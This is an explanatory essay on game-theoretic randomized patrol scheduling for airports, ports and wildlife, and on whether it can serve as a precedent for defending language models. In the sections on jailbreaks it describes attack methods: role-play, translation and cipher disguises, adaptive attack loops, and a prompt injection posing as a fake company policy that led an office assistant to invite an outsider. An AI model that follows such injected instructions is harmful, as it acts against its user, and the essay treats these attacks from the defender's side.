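# Randomized patrol schedules as a precedent for defending language models

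## Patrol schedules, watching attackers and jailbreaks: the basic concepts

A randomized patrol schedule assigns guards to places each day by chance, using odds calculated beforehand. Security services use such schedules because they have fewer guards than places to protect, and because attackers can watch the guards before acting. Since 2007, software that calculates the odds has come mainly from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to face a related problem. They want to stop people from extracting dangerous help, and those people can study the defense before and during an attack.

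### Too few guards and an attacker who watches

If a checkpoint stands on the same road every Monday, an attacker who watches for a few weeks can learn to avoid it. Police could tell officers to vary their routine, but Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) point out in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that people are bad at producing random sequences and fall back into patterns. Choosing posts by rolling a die avoids this problem, but it guards a minor entrance as often as a crowded terminal. The choice can instead be weighted by the value of each place. They argue that this still falls short because it ignores an attacker who knows the weights and adjusts to them.

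Suppose one guard protects two gates. An attacker gains 10 by getting through the first gate, 5 by getting through the second, and nothing at a guarded gate. If the guard always stands at the first gate, the attacker goes through the second and gains 5. If the guard chooses a gate each morning by tossing a fair coin, the attacker goes to the first gate, finds it unguarded half the time, and again gains 5 on average. The defender does no better with the coin toss than with the fixed schedule, even though the attacker can't predict where the guard will be.

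Now suppose the guard stands at the first gate with probability *p*. The attacker's expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) at the first gate and 5*p* at the second, and he picks the gate where it is larger. The defender does best by making the two equal, at *p* = 2/3. The attacker then averages 3.33 at either gate, even if he knows the odds exactly.

With two gates, the best odds happen to be proportional to the gates' values, which makes a die loaded that way look like a better rule than it is. Adding a third gate worth 5 makes the values 10, 5 and 5. Proportional odds then put the guard at the first gate half the time, so an attacker who goes there averages 5. Odds of 60, 20 and 20 percent hold his average to 4 at every gate.

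### Defender, attacker, odds and draw

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the basic model, in which a defender has a limited number of guards and an attacker chooses one target. A schedule (a "pure strategy" in game theory) is a complete assignment of guards to targets. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over schedules, such as guarding the first gate two days in three. The draw is the schedule that the random choice produces on a particular morning. A target's coverage probability is the chance that it has a guard when the attack comes.

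Each target also has four payoffs, one for each side with and without a guard present. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the defender gains 5 if the attacked target has a guard and loses 20 if it does not, while the attacker loses 10 or gains 30. With these payoffs, the attacker breaks even on average when the target is guarded 75 percent of the time, and above that he should expect to lose by attacking. In most of these models, the payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it had a guard. If someone attacks terminal 1 while it is unguarded, the payoffs are the same whether the guard was in terminal 2 or terminal 3.

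In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a mixed strategy first, and the attacker observes it and then picks his best target. The usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is the defender's best commitment if the attacker responds this way and breaks ties in her favor. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the standard explanation for why an attacker would believe the commitment. The defender has to act every day and the attacker does not, so he can watch for a while, and her habits earn her a reputation.

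Such a reputation can help the defender. In one of Conitzer's small games, one action gives the defender a better result than any other, whatever her opponent does. If both sides move at once, she plays it and gets 2. If her opponent knows that she plays a seemingly inferior action half the time, he changes his reply and she gets 6.5. In the two-gate game, commitment neither helps nor harms the defender if the attacker's gain equals her loss.

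The defender can therefore make the odds public, but must keep the draw secret. An attacker who could see each morning where the guard stood would collect 5 on two days out of three and 10 on the third, an average of 6.67, which is worse for the defender than never randomizing. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, note that most models, including those behind the deployed systems they cite, assume that the attacker can't see any of the draw.

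Their example has two guards and four targets, and the best coverage probabilities give the defender an expected result of 0. If the guards cover targets 1 and 2 on some days and 3 and 4 on the others, and the attacker can see whether target 1 is guarded, the defender's expected result drops to −1.33. The coverage probabilities are the same as before, but the attacker can now infer from target 1 which other targets are guarded. The best fix is to guard target 1 every day, so that looking at it reveals nothing, which raises the expected result to −0.33.

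So far, an attacker who ran into the guard has lost only his time. Adding a penalty for capture makes the same guard much more effective. If the attacker loses 5 when caught, the guard's best strategy shifts to covering the first gate with 60 percent probability, and the attacker's average gain falls from 3.33 to 1. Once the penalty passes about 7, neither gate is worth trying.

### The systems in use

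Six systems recur in this literature.

- The Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints and route dog patrols.
- The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS in October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights.
- The US Transportation Security Administration tried out GUARDS, for security work inside airports, at one undisclosed airport around 2011; *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) mentions a possible extension to more than 400.
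- The US Coast Guard has planned boat patrols with PROTECT since April 2011, first in Boston and then, as Tambe, Jiang and colleagues, in *Computational Game Theory for Security*, report, in New York, Los Angeles and several other ports.
- The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had begun trials of TRUSTS, which schedules ticket inspections on the city's Metro Rail, by the time Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *TRUSTS*, described it.
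- Wildlife patrols first tested PAWS in Uganda in spring 2014 and in Malaysia that November, and it later went into regular use at a Malaysian site, according to Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *PAWS*.

These systems share the same mathematics, but their attackers differ in how often they can try and what they risk. A hijacker probably gets one attempt and may die in it, while a fare dodger can try on every ride and risks only a fine. A poacher sets snares and can come back next season, so Fang and colleagues treat poaching as a repeated game, with new data and a new calculation every few months. The work on poaching is probably a more useful precedent for language models than the work on hijacking.

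### Jailbreaks, injections and layers of defense

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to provide help it would otherwise refuse. Under the definition in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, an attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, transforms it into another prompt, and submits that prompt instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the reply fulfills the original request. The judge does not look at the transformed prompt, since the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. The US standards agency NIST (2025) catalogs common disguises, including role-play, translation into a less common language,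 and encoding the request in a cipher the model can still read.

A jailbreak is an attack by the user against the intentions of the model's developer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for an attack on the user by an outsider, who hides instructions in a web page, an email or other material that the model will read. NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when the user is the attacker, so the two terms can overlap. In one of the paper's successful tests, the injection was written as a fake company access policy that required an office assistant to invite a certain outsider to the company's chat before it could finish its task. Attacks are more serious when models work as agents, meaning that they use tools and act on a user's behalf. The harm then grows from wrong text to wrong actions, as *From Models to Services* (2026) puts it.

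An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on how the particular defense works or responds. Nasr and colleagues describe it as a loop of proposing a prompt, seeing how well it works and changing it. A person or a program can run the loop. They assume that the attacker knows the defense's design, which is an old rule in cryptography, and distinguish three levels of access: the attacker may see the model's inner workings, only its replies and the numerical scores behind them, or only the final text. Researchers report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, the share of attack goals reached. This rate means little without the query budget, the number of attempts the attacker was allowed.

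Since no single safeguard is reliable, developers combine several. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and describes safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure matters less. NIST lists more specific safeguards: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, logging what users do, banning some users and limiting how many queries users may send. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses the same term for a combination of alignment training, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The layers may not fail independently, though. NIST warns that a filter built on a language model can miss the same things as the model it monitors.

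### Translating patrols into queries

With both vocabularies in place, the terms line up roughly as follows.

| Term | On patrol | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A terminal, a flight, a patch of forest | A harmful answer, or a harmful action by an agent |
| Schedule | Today's posts and routes | One configuration of filters, thresholds and instructions |
| Mixed strategy | Odds over schedules | Odds over configurations, if the developer randomizes at all |
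| Draw | The schedule in force today | The configuration that handles this query |
| Surveillance | Watching patrols for days or weeks | Sending queries and reading replies, or practicing on another model |
| Attempt | An assault, a snare | A query, or a planted document |
| Getting caught | Arrest, death, a lost snare | A refusal, perhaps a closed account |

Some of these rows fit badly, including the one for the target. At an airport, the attacker's goal and the way in are nearly the same place, and a guard at the gate protects what lies behind it. With a language model, a huge number of differently worded prompts may lead to the same harmful answer. It seems more accurate to compare each wording to a gate and the answer to what lies behind it. The developer then has more gates to guard than anyone can count, all leading to the same answer, so the unequal values that make patrol odds interesting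 largely disappear.

The assumption about surveillance fits chatbots even less well. In the patrol models, the attacker watches first and acts later. Conitzer calls this order crucial to the argument for commitment, and a footnote in his paper explicitly sets aside repeated play by the attacker. Someone attacking a chatbot, however, learns about its defense from each attempt. He can also learn some things without querying the target, because, as NIST notes, certain attacks developed on models with public weights also work on closed ones.

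*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking as a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. But in this version, the defender commits to a particular response in each round, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. The attacker in the airport game has quite different information, since he reacts to the odds of each patrol.

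### What the patrol models take for granted

Jain and colleagues named four features that make a setting suitable for their method: intelligent players, strategies that the other side can observe, targets of unequal value, and too few resources to cover them all. They listed computer networks as one possible setting. They left out the number of attempts an attacker can make and the consequences of a failed attempt, perhaps because both are obvious at an airport. These six features are the assumptions to test against language models.

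1. The defender commits. She settles on odds and keeps to them long enough for an attacker to learn them. A developer can keep to odds more exactly than a police force can, since software does not call in sick, but a developer can also change the whole defense overnight.

2. The attacker learns the odds but not the draw. This is shaky even for patrols. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) observes that many attackers do little surveillance and that nobody can observe plainclothes police, while Tambe and colleagues call the assumption of perfect knowledge simplistic, given that watching has its costs. With a chatbot the worry runs the other way, since a reply may reveal something about the draw.

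3. Guards are scarce. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a cheap first check sees all the traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a stronger classifier. In a sense every gate has a guard. What remains scarce is the stronger check, along with the patience of honest users whose queries a filter wrongly blocks.

4. Attempts are few. A query takes seconds to send, so any limit has to come from the developer or from the attacker's budget. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures safeguards by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. Of four leading models tested in July 2026, two broke for under $300 each and two held, so the answer may differ a good deal from one developer to the next.

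5. Failure is costly. Han and Zhu give their attacker 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a blocked attempt, the same terms as in the two-gate game before capture had a price. Bans and identity checks could raise that price, by an amount that depends on how easily a banned user can open another account.

6. The defender knows the targets and what they are worth. Fang and colleagues had already given up part of this in the forest, where animals move with the seasons, and worked with ranges of values in place of exact ones. They could at least draw a grid over the map and count the cells. Nobody has a comparable map of all the prompts that might work.

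## How a randomized patrol schedule is computed

A patrol scheduler takes four numbers for each target and produces a schedule of where officers should be and when. It first finds the best odds, which takes nearly all of the computing, and then uses them to draw the schedule at random.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

The four numbers are the payoffs to each side with and without a guard at the target. If *c* is the target's coverage probability, an attack there has these expected payoffs:

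- for the defender, *c* × (her payoff with a guard) + (1 − *c*) × (her payoff without one)
- for the attacker, *c* × (his payoff with a guard) + (1 − *c*) × (his payoff without one)

In the earlier example from Jain and colleagues, the defender receives 5 if the attacked target is covered and −20 if it is not, while the attacker receives −10 if it is covered and 30 if it is not. At 60 percent coverage, the defender's expected payoff is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−20) = −5, and the attacker's is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 30 = 6. The targets with the highest expected payoff for the attacker form the attack set.

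A strong Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the defender's odds and a rule that gives the attacker's target for any odds she might adopt. It must meet three conditions. For any odds, the attacker's target must give him the highest expected payoff. If several targets tie, he must choose the one that is best for the defender. The defender's odds must give her the highest expected payoff possible, given that he responds by this rule.

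The defender can usually break a tie in her own favor by slightly changing how often she plays each action, so the condition about ties gives her little extra. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) gives a small game in which the follower makes the reply the leader wants as long as she plays her second action more than half the time. Her payoff is 3.49 if she plays it 51 percent of the time and 3.499 if she plays it 50.1 percent of the time. At exactly 50 percent the follower is indifferent, and the condition credits her with 3.5, which she can get as close to as she likes by staying just above 50 percent. Jain and colleagues add the technical reason that every Stackelberg game has a strong equilibrium, whereas some have no equilibrium if the attacker breaks ties against the defender.

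### Three terminals

Suppose a defender has one canine unit to patrol an airport with three terminals. The terminals are worth 8, 4 and 2 to an attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a method called ORIGAMI that is simple enough to follow by hand. With no coverage, the attacker goes to terminal 1 and gains 8. The method first raises coverage of terminal 1 to 0.5, which lowers its value to him to 8 × 0.5 = 4, the same as terminal 2. It then raises coverage of both terminals, keeping their values to him equal. Lowering both values to 2, the value of terminal 3, would take coverage of 0.75 and 0.5, but that adds up to 1.25 and one unit can supply only 1. The unit's remaining 0.5 is therefore split between the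 first two terminals, which end with coverage of 0.667 and 0.333.

Terminal 3 gets no coverage because the attacker would gain 2 there for certain, but can expect 2.67 at either of the other terminals. Covering it would take coverage away from a terminal he does want to attack. This reasoning depends on the estimate of 2 being right. If terminal 3 is worth 3 to him, he can attack it unopposed and gain more than the 2.67 the defender thought was his maximum.

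With a second unit, there is enough coverage to bring all three terminals level, and the remaining 0.75 can lower them further.

| Terminal | Value if unguarded | Coverage, one unit | Attacker's expected gain | Coverage, two units | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.667 | 2.67 | 0.857 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 2.67 | 0.714 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.429 | 1.14 |

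Officers can't follow a coverage of 0.714, so the software converts the coverage figures into probabilities for whole schedules. Two units can stand at terminals {1,2}, {1,3} or {2,3}. Each pair leaves exactly one terminal unguarded, so the probability of {1,2} must equal the probability that terminal 3 is unguarded, which is 0.571. Similarly, {1,3} gets 0.286 and {2,3} gets 0.143. The computer then picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.571, the units go to terminals 1 and 2. If it is from 0.571 to 0.857, they go to 1 and 3, and if it is higher, they go to 2 and 3.

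### Several kinds of attacker

The Los Angeles airport police wanted the model to include at least four types of attacker. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) mentions terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, who would value the same terminal differently. The defender doesn't know which type is coming, but she can give each a probability, such as 20 percent for a well-financed group and 80 percent for an amateur. Every type sees the same patrol odds and picks the target that is best for him. Game theorists call this a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

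The older way to solve such a game, the Harsanyi transformation, merges the attacker types into one composite attacker. Each of his options combines one action for every type. With eight terminals and four types, he has 8⁴ = 4,096 options, and a fifth type would multiply that by eight.

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) avoid the merger in *Playing Games for Security* with an algorithm named DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). The attacker types don't affect one another, so DOBSS can score the defender's schedule probabilities against each type separately and add up the scores, weighted by how likely each type is. It does this with a single mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which every formula is linear and some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns include the probability of each schedule and, for each attacker type, a row of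 zeros with a single 1 marking the target he attacks.

The program must make sure that each type's 1 falls on a target he would actually choose. For each type and each target it therefore requires

0 ≤ *a* − (the type's expected payoff at that target) ≤ (1 − *q*) × *M*

Here *q* is the zero or one for that target, *M* is a very large number, and *a* is an unknown that stands for the type's best payoff. The left inequality makes *a* at least as large as this attacker's payoff from any target. Where *q* is 1, the right side becomes zero, so the attacker's payoff from the marked target must equal *a*. Where *q* is 0, the right side is so large that the right inequality has no effect. So only a target that gives the attacker his best payoff can be marked with a 1. If several qualify, the program marks the one that is best for the defender, because it is maximizing her payoff, and this satisfies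 the condition about ties.

Finding the best odds against several types is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large instance. DOBSS was fast enough for a problem of the airport's size. Pita and colleagues ran it on a week of canine games, each with 784 possible assignments of the dogs, and it handled four attacker types within 80 seconds. The earlier method they tested could handle only two types within the 20-minute limit. They also tested how much the 20–80 guess matters, using two types and two checkpoints. The best odds stayed the same when the second type's share was anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, and changed only outside that range. This is reassuring about the guessed shares, but the test did not vary each type's payoffs.

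### Too many schedules to list

DOBSS gives every possible schedule its own probability, which is practical for 784 schedules. But Kiekintveld and colleagues calculate that 10 units and 100 targets already allow about 17 trillion schedules, and the air marshals have thousands of flights to consider.

A solver called ERASER leaves the schedules out of the calculation and finds the best probability of covering each target. This works because the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target is guarded, so two mixed strategies with the same coverage probabilities give both sides the same expected payoffs, however differently they combine the guards. For 100 targets and 10 guards, ERASER needs 100 coverage probabilities that add up to at most 10. It finds them with the same kind of inequalities as DOBSS.

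The defender still needs actual schedules, so some mixture of them must produce the coverage that the solver has chosen. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that such a mixture always exists if any unit can go to any target. Korzhyk and colleagues show how to find it quickly, using a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann. They make a table with a row for each unit and a column for each target, and enter the probability of each assignment. As long as no row or column sums to more than 1, by the theorem the table is a weighted average of ordinary schedules, in which each unit has at most one target and no two units share a target. The number of schedules in the average grows only with the square of the number of units and targets, so a computer can easily store them all and draw from them.

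The assumption that any officer can be sent anywhere doesn't hold for air marshals. A marshal based in Los Angeles has to fly tours that start and end there. ERASER-C (the C stands for "constrained") handles this by assigning probabilities to tours, separately for the marshals of each home office. It adds these up to get the coverage of each flight and checks that no office sends out more marshals than it has. The constraints can rule out probabilities that look feasible. For example, if the only tours are flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, a single marshal can't spend half his days on flight 1 and half on flight 3 without being on flight 2 every day.

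With tours, there may also be no set of schedules that achieves the coverage probabilities. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, three guards each protect two of six targets at a time, and only six pairings of targets are possible. No placement of the guards covers more than five targets, even though using every pairing half the time appears to cover all six all the time. Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that the air marshals' problem, with round trips and different home offices, is NP-hard. Kiekintveld and colleagues had already noticed the difficulty and reported that simple approximations came close to the intended coverage on realistic data.

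Reports of how far these methods scale are hard to reconcile. Jain and colleagues ran ERASER-C on a week of real flights to one region, 2,571 flights, with up to 500 hypothetical marshals, and every run finished in under 15 minutes. But *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) reports that the best optimal solver for the air marshals' problem could handle about 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights leave the United States each day. The 200-flight figure probably covers only solvers that guarantee both the best odds and schedules that achieve them.

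### Where the payoffs come from

None of these solvers can check whether the payoffs are right. For the airport, police experts supplied confidential formulas that combine passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attacker might get. ARMOR uses them to get each day's values. A checkpoint's value also depends on traffic, since officers are more likely to miss someone on a busy road.

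The air marshals couldn't rate every flight by hand, because 2,571 flights in a week with four payoffs each would have required 10,284 entries. IRIS users instead rate attributes that flights share, following a standard method that breaks terrorism risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. This took 114 entries in the test that Jain and colleagues describe, and doubling the number of flights would not add any.

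Experts estimated the attackers' payoffs, since nobody could ask the attackers. ARMOR's designers didn't assume that the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss, because an attacker might welcome the publicity even if the police caught him. PROTECT began with the simpler assumption that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT* that, for Boston, a contractor's risk analysts set the values from likely deaths, injuries and economic damage.

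### The roster and the officers

ARMOR solves a separate game for each time slot and prints the randomly drawn assignments as a spreadsheet, with a row for each hour and a column for each post. An early version told the dog handlers exactly where to go from minute to minute. The handlers disliked it, and the researchers switched to a coarser plan that let the handlers decide the details.

Officers can also change the roster. They may force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one within a group of time slots, because they sometimes have information the software lacks, such as a tip about a particular road. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, where A and B matter a lot and C matters very little. The computed probabilities are 70 percent for A and B, 15 percent for A and C, and 15 percent for B and C. If an officer forbids C, the checkpoints are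 certain to be on A and B.

Doing this once, for a reason the attacker can't foresee, probably does little harm. If it becomes a habit, C drops from 30 percent coverage to none, and anyone watching can find out. Pita and colleagues warn that frequent constraints can completely change the computed odds, which are then no longer guaranteed to be the best. ARMOR displays an alert when someone forces a combination that should be rare or forbids one that should be common, but it leaves the decision to the officer. The software also lets officers ask for another draw from the same odds. Jain and colleagues say that officers rarely do this. Redrawing until a roster looks sensible would alter the odds too.

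A rule meant to add variety can help the attacker. Before ARMOR, the airport's checkpoints followed a rotation with some random changes, and the same road never had a checkpoint two days in a row. Anyone who noticed this knew each morning that yesterday's road would have no checkpoint. Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watches for up to 100 days and looks for simple patterns like this. Schedules drawn from the computed odds did better against this attacker than a strict rotation, and better than random schedules whose only restriction was that no road repeats on consecutive days.

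### Boats and imperfect attackers

What a schedule should be was less obvious for the Coast Guard. The first version of PROTECT let a boat travel from any target to nearly any other. This required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and ignored that a crew can watch several targets from one spot. The Coast Guard also saw it as micromanagement. The researchers then grouped neighboring targets into patrol areas, nine of them in their model of Boston. They redefined a schedule as a closed walk, a route through adjacent areas that starts and ends at the base and fits within a time limit.

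The crew carries out an activity in each area, even if that is only passing through. Longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker, so a visit counts as partial protection. If an activity has effectiveness *A*, the defender's payoff is *A* × (her reward for stopping the attack) + (1 − *A*) × (her penalty for failing). With an effectiveness of 0.5, a reward of 150 and a penalty of −50, her payoff is 50.

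The number of routes grows quickly, but many of them are interchangeable. PROTECT ignores the order of the areas and, where a boat visits the same area twice, counts only the more effective activity. In An and colleagues' example, this merges five routes into three strategies. PROTECT then drops one of the three because another visits the same areas and is more effective in one of them. For patrols of up to 90 minutes, these two steps reduced the memory needed from 540 megabytes to 20. After finding the best probability for each strategy, PROTECT turns the strategy back into all the routes it stands for, gives them equal chances, and picks the starting time at random.

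PROTECT also gave up the attacker who always finds the best target. It uses quantal response instead, a model that had predicted people's choices well in laboratory games. If Gᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff at target *i*, he attacks it with probability

qᵢ = exp(λGᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λGⱼ)

where the sum runs over all targets. The parameter λ sets how much noise there is in his choice. At λ = 0, every exponential equals 1 and he picks a target blindly, each with the same chance. As λ goes to infinity, he becomes the perfectly rational attacker of the earlier systems. In between, better targets attract him more, and a costly mistake is less likely than a cheap one.

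In the three-terminal example with one dog, the attacker's expected payoffs are 2.67, 2.67 and 2. With λ = 1.5, he attacks each of the first two terminals 42 percent of the time and the third about 16 percent of the time, although the third is never his best choice. The defender's best response is to cover the first terminal with a probability of roughly 0.69 and the second with roughly 0.31. The third still gets no coverage, because attacks there are too rare and do too little damage to justify sending the dog.

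The best odds are harder to compute against such an attacker. The defender's average payoff depends on her coverage through the exponentials, and the resulting curve can have several peaks, so a method that only moves uphill may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. PROTECT's solver, PASAQ, approximates the curved functions with straight segments. This turns the problem back into a mixed-integer linear program, with a known bound on the error.

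The researchers also had to choose a value for λ. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker at λ = 0.5 behaves almost randomly and one at λ = 4 nearly always picks the same target. Coast Guard experts ruled out both extremes, so the researchers used the range between them. They computed the best patrols for different assumed values of λ and tested each set against attackers from the whole range, with every value equally likely. Patrols designed for λ = 1.5 performed best on average. The researchers therefore chose 1.5 as a compromise between possible attackers and did not estimate it from the behavior of real ones. The value also depends on the units of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. An and colleagues call the choice of λ a complex issue that needs further work.

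### Simulated gains over uniform randomization

The simplest alternative is to give every post the same chance. Jain and colleagues compared the two methods using the airport's canine games. Six dogs placed uniformly gave the defender an average payoff of −1.47 over four games. With computed odds, she got 1.11 from three dogs, 3.38 from five and 4.41 from six, so three dogs placed with computed odds did better than six placed uniformly. The ratio is similar in the three-terminal example, where the attacker gets 2.67 against either one dog placed with the computed odds or two placed uniformly.

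These scores assume the model's own attacker, who knows the odds, has the payoffs that the police gave him, and always chooses his best target. With the same number of dogs, the computed odds can't score worse than uniform odds, because the solver maximizes this score and uniform odds are among its options. Three dogs with computed odds also outscored six with uniform odds, which was not certain beforehand and suggests that the terminals differ a lot in value. These results give little evidence about an attacker who wants something else or who hasn't watched the patrols.

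The computed schedule's advantage over uniform odds was smaller for flights. In the largest test on a week of real flights with invented payoffs, uniform odds scored 81 percent as much as the computed schedule. In another simulation, with two checkpoints and two types of attacker, the advantage disappeared when only the second type was present, because that type did not attack under either schedule.

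In PROTECT's simulations, λ ranged from 0 to 6, with higher values representing a more rational attacker. Uniform patrols did well against an attacker who chose at random, but quickly got worse as λ increased. Patrols designed for λ = 1.5 beat those designed for a perfectly rational attacker throughout the range of λ that the Coast Guard considered realistic.

In *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, Shieh, An and colleagues then tested the patrols with each target's actual coverage differing from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. The λ = 1.5 patrols did better at every value of λ tested. They explain that planning for a perfect attacker leaves several targets tied as the defender's worst, so a shortfall in coverage at any one of them hurts her. In the three-terminal example, if the dog is at terminal 1 only 57 percent of the time instead of 67, the attacker's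 expected gain there rises from 2.67 to 3.47.

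## What theory says about attackers who observe and attackers who try again

The schedules described so far are best against an attacker who knows the odds exactly and strikes once. A real attacker may know less, may see part of the schedule drawn for that day, or may fail and try again. Theorists have studied imperfect knowledge in some detail, and for many patrols it makes little difference. Repeated attempts can matter much more, and their effect can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

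### Planning without knowing whether anyone watches

An attacker who skips surveillance has to guess where the guards will be. Game theorists model this case as both sides moving at the same time and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. This seems to pose a dilemma for the defender, who may need one strategy for an attacker who watches and another for one who doesn't, but can't tell which she faces.

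*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* shows that many patrols can be planned without knowing whether the attacker will watch them. If any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover just part of it, every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy. A defender who plans for surveillance is then still making a best response if there was none, provided the attacker plays his side of an equilibrium.

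The proof begins by showing that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best expected payoff. This is well known when the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. It also holds when their payoffs differ, because in a simultaneous game she can't influence where he strikes. She considers only how much a guard would help at each target and how likely an attack there is. Replacing her payoffs with the negative of his changes how much a guard helps at each target, but a matching change in his attack probabilities cancels the effect, so her equilibrium strategies stay the same.

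The remaining step is to show that a Stackelberg strategy also minimizes the attacker's payoff. If it left him 5 when the defender could have held him to 4, she could start from a strategy that holds him to 4 and reduce the coverage of his old favorite targets until each is worth slightly more than 4 to him. They would still be his favorites, but they would have more coverage than when they were worth 5. The defender would be better off, so the original strategy can't have been her best commitment. She can reduce coverage this way only if guards can leave some of their targets uncovered, which is why the theorem needs its condition.

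The airport police meet the condition because each checkpoint or dog covers one place. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* counts port patrols as meeting it too. The air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out and back protects both flights. In principle he could protect only one by traveling as an ordinary passenger on the other, but he would have to commit to ignoring a hijacking there, and the attacker would have to believe it.

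One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong with tours. A single guard can cover either targets A and B or targets C and D. The attacker gets 5 at A if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded. At B he gets 4 if it is unguarded and 3 if it is guarded, and at C or D he gets at most 1. The defender gets 9 or 10 if the attacker chooses A, but −3 or −2 if the attacker chooses B.

If the attacker watches, the defender covers A and B half the time. Both targets are then worth 3.5 to him, he breaks the tie by attacking A, and she averages 9.5. If he doesn't watch, she has no reason to send the guard to C and D, which nobody attacks, so the guard always covers A and B. The attacker expects this and picks B, and she gets −2.

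Such games seem to be rare when there is only one attack. The paper reports results from 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack and tours of two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 percent of games, and these cases disappeared as the number of possible tours grew. This is encouraging for the air marshals, who have many short tours to choose from, although the random payoffs may not resemble theirs.

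### Several targets at once

If a coordinated group strikes several targets at once, the equivalence may fail even when each guard covers only one target. The same paper gives an example with one guard, three targets and an attacker who hits two of them.

| Target | Defender, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Attacker, if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
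| B | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

The defender mainly wants to keep the attacker away from A. If he watches, she covers A two-thirds of the time and B and C one-sixth each, which makes all three equally attractive to him. He breaks the tie by attacking B and C, and she loses 5 in total. If he doesn't watch, covering A can't deter him, and a guard there reduces her loss from an attack by only 1, compared with 3 at B or C. She therefore splits the guard between B and C. He attacks A and one of the others, and she loses 12.5.

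In this example, wrongly assuming that the attacker hasn't been watching adds much more to the defender's loss than wrongly assuming that he has. If she plans for a watcher and he attacks without watching, as in the Nash equilibrium, she loses 12.83 when she could have lost 12.5. If she plans for an attacker who hasn't been watching and he has, she loses 12.5 when she could have lost 5. One example can't establish a rule, but it suggests that a defender in doubt should assume that someone is watching.

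Assuming that attackers observe the defender's strategy makes the best strategy harder to compute when several attacks come at once. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives a fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in this setting, but proves that finding the best Stackelberg strategy, which relies on that assumption, is NP-hard. In the paper's random games, the two solutions often differed as soon as the attacker could hit two targets.

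Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, describe another case in which the difference disappears. In their model, a defender places sensors along the links of a network and an attacker sends intruders to as many targets as he likes. If he breaks ties in her favor, the defender does at least as well when he observes her odds as in a Nash equilibrium. Her payoffs are identical in the two cases if her loss is always the same multiple of his gain, whether or not she detects the attack. The example with targets A, B and C does not meet this condition, because a guard lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 at every target but raises the defender's by 1 at A and by 3 at B or C.

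### A handful of observations

Most real surveillance gives an attacker some knowledge of the odds, but not the exact odds. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models an attacker who starts with a belief about the schedule, watches a fixed number of draws from it, updates his belief and attacks the target that then looks best. Watching more draws doesn't always help him.

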